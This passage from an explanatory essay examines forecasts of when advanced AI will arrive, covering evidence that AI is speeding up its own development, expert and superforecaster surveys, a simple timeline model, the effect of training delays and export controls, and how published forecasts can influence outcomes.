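Suppose successful networks score 90 and failed ones score 10, and the share of runs that succeed is 20 percent for small networks, 60 percent for medium ones and 95 percent for large ones. The average score rises smoothly, from 26 to 58 to 86. But a developer who trains one network of each size has a 46 percent chance of seeing the ability appear suddenly at the medium size, and a 30 percent chance of seeing it only at the large size. The developer could forecast the average by training a hundred networks at each size, much as Music Lab could estimate a song's chances by running several markets,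 but nobody can afford to do that with a leading model.

This is sensitivity to the initial condition, but a developer knows every starting parameter exactly, unlike a pinball player, who can't know exactly where the ball is. Still, nobody has a quicker way to find out what model those parameters will produce than to carry out the training. If a small model fails, developers can at least try again with another seed.

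Most of this evidence comes from small networks and artificial tasks, although Zhao and colleagues also found two clusters in a group of language models tested on MMLU. The accurate forecast of GPT-4's loss suggests the seed has little effect on a large model's average performance, but it may matter more for particular abilities that a model either learns or doesn't.

### What could break the overall trend

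Reasoning models have already broken one trend, and the timing could not have been predicted from earlier scores. Another new training method could do the same. Growth in computing could also slow, or developers could agree to hold back, as Anthropic's chief executive has urged them to.

Researchers now watch most closely for signs that AI is speeding up its own development. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarizes METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic, published in November 2026. Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) on the company's own version of Epoch's index. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused this. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration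 to the use of AI but considered that share very uncertain. METR also warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of public models could reflect either a lasting acceleration or a single step up followed by the old rate of progress. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released, and the company removed much of the supporting evidence from the published report. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the speed-up.

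In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing and organizational investment. But in an interview published at the end of November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, attributed the faster pace of development to AI that helps build its successors, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026).

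The two statements can both be true. AI may do a growing share of the work while the remaining problems get harder, which would keep the index on its earlier trend. Or the effect may have become visible only with the models released since October. But the October report is based on a measured index, while Kavukcuoglu's statement is an executive's judgment about the company's own products, so the measurement deserves more weight until DeepMind publishes a newer one.

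Speeding up individual tasks speeds up research as a whole by less. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. If half of a research project's time goes to such work and half to waiting for experiments to finish, the same speed-up makes the whole project about 1.3 times as fast. The pilot covered a single task with an easily measured result, so the gain on other research could be smaller or larger.

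METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times and had little confidence in the conclusion. Going by Epoch's figures, if the best public score had started to rise twice as fast in June 2026, it would have taken about five months to leave the 90 percent range around the old trend. Outsiders would take longer to notice such a change if companies kept their best models to themselves.

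## Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, and how forecasts affect the outcome

Forecasters can turn a trend in AI capability into an arrival date only if they decide what level of capability counts as advanced AI. They disagree about both the level and the trend, and their dates range from 2027 to 2116.

### What each date refers to

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90 percent of the economically useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that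 happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

That assumption makes the dates look earlier than they are. If the chance of arrival this century is 80 percent, and half of that probability falls by 2050, the chance of arrival by 2050 is 40 percent. The experts' answers reach an overall chance of 50 percent only around 2057.

Wording can move a date even further. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organization RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines, but the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption,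 in both questions. Machines that could do every task better could also do every job, so much of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts more specific milestones. One is the *superhuman AI researcher*, which is reached when a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) predicted that this would probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress much.

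| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labor | 2116 |
| Metaculus, 2025 | Set thresholds for general AI | About 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 (middle half 2039 to 2065) |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |
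| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028 |

The widest disagreement is mostly about how fast AI will improve, not about definitions. Automating all white-collar work is close to the panel's definition of AGI, but the panel's experts gave it only about a 20 percent chance by 2039 (a quarter of 80 percent). The panel also required a commercial product and general agreement that it was AGI, and its experts answered six months earlier. The AI Futures Project assumed no deliberate slowdown. These differences might account for a few years of the gap, but hardly for all of it.

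In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues found that about half of the variance in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. If the experts settled all their disagreements, the standard deviation would shrink by only about 30 percent, which would still leave a wide range.

### Dates that move by years within months

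In a 2023 survey, researchers' median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task was 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. Sarma and colleagues report that the expected wait for general AI on Metaculus had shrunk from 50 years to about five by 2025.

Forecasters who expect to move their dates earlier next year should move them now, so a well-made forecast shouldn't drift in a predictable direction. Forecasts in the surveys and on Metaculus shifted mostly in one direction, which suggests that forecasters had been too slow to learn from the evidence.

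FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, two of the scenario's writers, moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead explain the second change. Kokotajlo's median date for an *automated coder*, a system that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was new data on task time horizons. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the task length an automated coder would need to handle 80 percent of the time, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. If time horizons double every four months, as he estimates, that change alone moves the date about six months earlier.

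The largest revision came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times its rate without AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the group's most aggressive, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

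The evidence behind this revision is hard to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed data from METR's report, saying it could have helped competitors. Naam's figures on real research at OpenAI and Google are another reason for doubt. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the revisions go in the right direction and should have come months earlier, but worries that some people are now overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

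### How a model turns measurements into a date

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project's August forecast, includes a simple model that shows where such dates come from. If AI makes programmers *u* times as fast, the model assumes that the gain, *u* − 1, doubles at regular intervals. The time until the speed-up reaches some target *u*\* is

*T* = *d* × log₂[(*u*\* − 1)/(*u* − 1)]

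where *d* is the doubling time. Kokotajlo estimated a speed-up of 2 in August, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows how the date changes with the first two inputs.

| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
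| 1.2 | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | April 2030 |
| 2 | 3.6 months | November 2027 |

All of these inputs have some support. In an internal survey, Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold speed-up, which was probably too high. A METR study found speed-ups by factors of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought were too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. The forecast date therefore varies by about two and a half years depending on how much AI helps programmers today. Better measurement could remove much of that uncertainty.

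The August forecast also used two other methods, based on task time horizons and on AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo chose the inputs for all three methods and got about the same date from each, which made him slightly more confident. But the group acknowledged that its existing views might have influenced its choices, and the surprise in November is a further reason to give such agreement little weight. Errors in a model can also shift a forecast. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the group says that correcting one mistake in an earlier model would have moved its median by about nine months.

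### Do accidents average out?

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, argues for relying on broad trends. Computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades. Spending on AI hardware has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the past decade, and better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about 3 a year. Together, these multiply *effective compute* by about 11 each year, which the report rounds down to 10. It attributes most of the progress in algorithms to the accumulation of many small improvements rather than to a few breakthroughs. On this view, the failure of one project or the loss of one researcher has little effect on overall progress.

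If a milestone needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, it is three years away at this rate. If algorithms improve 6 times a year, as one estimate suggests, it is 2.2 years away. If spending stops growing, it is 4.6 years away. Errors about the trend therefore move the date by a year or two. But nobody knows how much effective compute the milestone needs. If it needs a billion times today's amount, it is nine years away even if the trend holds.

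Spending also doesn't average out as well as small improvements do, because a few companies account for much of it. One company's decision can move the total, as China's slowdown did for solar power. Genewein and colleagues accept that it is hard to say how computing power will translate into ability. They also warn that uncertainty grows so fast under exponential growth that a median date may not help people make decisions.

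In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Mark Fisher and John Severini contrast "transformationalists", who expect AGI to change society profoundly, with "skeptics", who doubt that AI can or will live up to such expectations. They argue that the two camps disagree mainly about questions of philosophy and history: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead it is reasonable to predict a technology, and whether technology as a whole keeps accelerating or levels off. They doubt that numerical forecasts are what divides the camps.

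The transformationalist view has been traced back to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 proposed a law of acceleration based on how fast coal production was doubling. Adams later extended the law to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues, more carefully, that each technology levels off but a new one takes over, so progress as a whole stays exponential. The history of computing fits this pattern, but Kurzweil extends it to the whole history of the universe, a claim that no forecast for the next few decades could test.

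Fisher and Severini are persuasive about what AGI would do to society and about dates several decades away. Their argument is weaker for the next few years, because events will soon test those forecasts whatever one's view of history. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI system would complete 3.4-hour tasks 80 percent of the time. METR published a result of 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey had closed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measured progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as the *AI 2027* scenario had predicted. By July 2026 they had raised this estimate to about 75 percent.

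### Exponential growth is not chaos

If AI progress is exponential, an error about its starting point shifts the forecast arrival date by a fixed amount. That shift doesn't grow over time, unlike small differences in pinball or the weather, which can lead to completely different futures. Suppose two companies' effective compute grows tenfold a year, and one company is a month behind the other. The absolute gap between them keeps growing, but the second company still reaches every milestone exactly one month after the first. The same is true if AI speeds up its own development, as long as the pace depends only on the level already reached.

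An error about how the growth rate changes is much more serious. Suppose a milestone is ten doublings away and the next doubling will take five months. If every doubling takes equally long, the milestone is 50 months away. If each takes 10 percent less time than the one before, it is 33 months away, and if each takes 10 percent more, it is 80 months away. After two doublings, the fastest and slowest cases are only a month apart, so early data would barely distinguish them. The forecasts differ because the model's assumption about growth differs, not because of sensitive dependence on the initial condition. Chaos may still affect some details, such as which training run succeeds, but that doesn't show that it determines the date.

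Greater uncertainty around the same median date makes an early arrival of advanced AI more likely, as well as a late one, so an uncertain date does not imply that advanced AI is far away. The panel's experts gave a 25 percent chance that AGI would arrive by 2039, if it comes this century. Someone with the same median of 2050 but a standard deviation of only five years would give that about a 1 percent chance.

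In November 2025, after Kokotajlo had moved his forecast later, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus declared in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI would not come during President Trump's second term. This was a mistake, because a later median makes an early arrival less likely but can't rule it out. Marcus was right that any one detailed scenario is very unlikely to happen as written, but that applies equally to detailed scenarios of slow progress.

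### What a few decisions changed in 2026

A small number of companies and officials can slow AI down. According to the legal publication Lawfare, the US Commerce Department used export controls on June 12, 2026, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Even if the withdrawal had stopped all progress for those 19 days, the best score on Epoch AI's index would have been only about 0.7 points lower, given its recent rate of growth. Likely scores for the next record-setting model span about ten points, so outsiders could not have detected the difference.

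OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking, as Rodriguez reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*. In November, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and no security incident had prompted the delay.

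The AI Futures Project estimated how much this delay and some stronger measures would slow progress. The table's figures come from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, except the last, which comes from Larsen and Dean (2026), *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
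| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks for a superhuman AI researcher, 4 weeks for automating white-collar work |
| Waiting 60 to 90 days | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |
| Limiting research on new capabilities to 15 percent of computing power | About a year for the start of very rapid self-improvement |

The first estimate is so small because, in the forecasting model, research continues during the delay. Engineers keep finding better methods and can use them in the postponed run. The main loss is the extra work the new AI model would have done had it been ready six weeks earlier. If the new AI model made research about 5 to 8 percent faster than the old one, we would expect to lose two or three days out of the 42. If it made research 50 percent faster, the loss would be two weeks. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too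 low.

A waiting period has more effect because it applies to every new model. Each delay slows the work on the next model, so the lost time adds up. A limit on computing power slows the research itself.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right, since six weeks might decide which company reaches some capability first while barely changing when that happens. Similarly, Bell's lead of a few hours over Gray mattered for the patent but did not affect when the telephone arrived.

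A slowdown at the leading companies may also slow their followers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. Lasting limits on the whole industry could therefore matter a great deal, though brief pauses at one company seem to matter little. The estimates in the table come from the group whose model had nearly ruled out the acceleration that METR reported in November, so their order is more trustworthy than the exact delays.

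### When people act on the forecast

Forecasts of AI may also change the decisions that determine when it arrives. Suppose *p* is the published chance that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027, and a higher *p* makes governments more likely to slow development. If the actual chance is

0.8 − 0.5*p*

then publishing a forecast of 0.8 lowers the chance to 0.4. Correcting the forecast to 0.4 raises the chance to 0.6, and correcting it again lowers the chance to 0.5. The corrections get smaller and settle at 0.8/1.5, or about 0.53, which is accurate even after everyone has read it.

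Grunberg and Modigliani's 1954 result holds whenever the actual chance of an event changes without jumps as the published chance changes. Both chances lie between 0 and 1, so a graph of the actual chance against the published one starts on or above the diagonal line where they are equal, and ends on or below it. A curve without jumps must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the published forecast is correct.

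If governments impose strict limits only once the forecast passes some threshold, there may be no accurate figure to publish, as with the drivers who all avoid the bridge. A sudden response can also make two different forecasts accurate. Suppose a high forecast attracts investors who speed up development. The chance of advanced AI arriving by a given date might then be 0.2 if the forecast is below 0.5 and 0.8 otherwise. Forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8 would both be accurate, and the forecaster's choice between them would influence the outcome.

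The AI Futures Project avoids this problem by forecasting what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Such a forecast leaves out any reaction to it, but if people do slow down, the forecast becomes hard to check. By the group's own estimates, the slowdowns so far, a six-week training delay and a 14-day waiting period, would explain a miss of a few weeks, but not of a year.

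The group would like people to prove its dates wrong. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it now proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040.

There is some evidence that warnings about AI have influenced policymakers. In May 2023 many prominent researchers signed a statement that AI could pose a risk of human extinction. Less than two weeks later, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed several steps toward global regulation, and Fisher and Severini report that he presented them as a direct response. But the statement gave no date, and the steps were proposals, not policy. Axios reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, but that doesn't show that it changed any decision. Marcus makes a much stronger claim, that the United States built its national AI policy around the idea that AGI was coming soon, but doesn't identify a policy that would otherwise have been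 different.

The evidence that forecasts affect investment is also weak. Sarma and colleagues say that models of AI progress increasingly shape investment, and Marcus calls *AI 2027* practically marketing material for AI companies. The scenario may have helped them raise money, but spending on AI hardware had already been growing about 2.5-fold a year for most of a decade when it came out, so it can't have started that trend.

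The clearest case of an expectation affecting development comes from Anthropic. In September 2026, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down, partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. The training delay followed within three months. Even here, Amodei seems to have relied more on what Anthropic could see of its own progress than on anyone's published forecast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that people can change the chance of disaster by how they build and govern AI, and so rejects comparing it to a roll of dice with fixed odds.

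### Planning without a date

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's effects will probably spread slowly, as those of electricity did, because people and organizations take time to adopt new technology. But they recommend policies that would help whether or not this forecast is right, especially ones that make society more resilient to attacks and accidents. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few companies, partly because that would create single points of failure.

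In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues reach a similar position, although they take automated AI research more seriously. They look for policies that have small downsides, or bring clear benefits, even if such research and its dangers prove unlikely. Examples include giving governments more information about how far AI companies have automated their research, and developing technology to verify compliance with international agreements.

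People with very different forecasts can agree on such measures. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of damage if AGI arrived by 2039. It is worthwhile if the chance of AGI by then is above 5 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put that chance at about 20 percent, and the AI Futures Project puts it much higher, so both should support the measure. If it would prevent only $2 billion of damage, the chance would have to exceed 50 percent, and they would disagree. A strict limit on computing power is more like the second case. It would be very costly if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, so the decision depends on when AGI is likely to arrive.

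Sarma and colleagues suggest preparing plans in advance and agreeing on triggers for reconsidering them. One trigger is an AI system that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, and another is the automation of more than half of AI research. Such triggers don't require anyone to predict a date, but they help only if the response is faster than the technology. OpenAI's best system could complete tasks of about one work week by September 2026. If task length doubled every four months, reaching four-week tasks would take eight months, and reaching tasks of more than half a year would take another year. A government that started drafting a law only at the four-week mark could easily take longer than that year to pass it.
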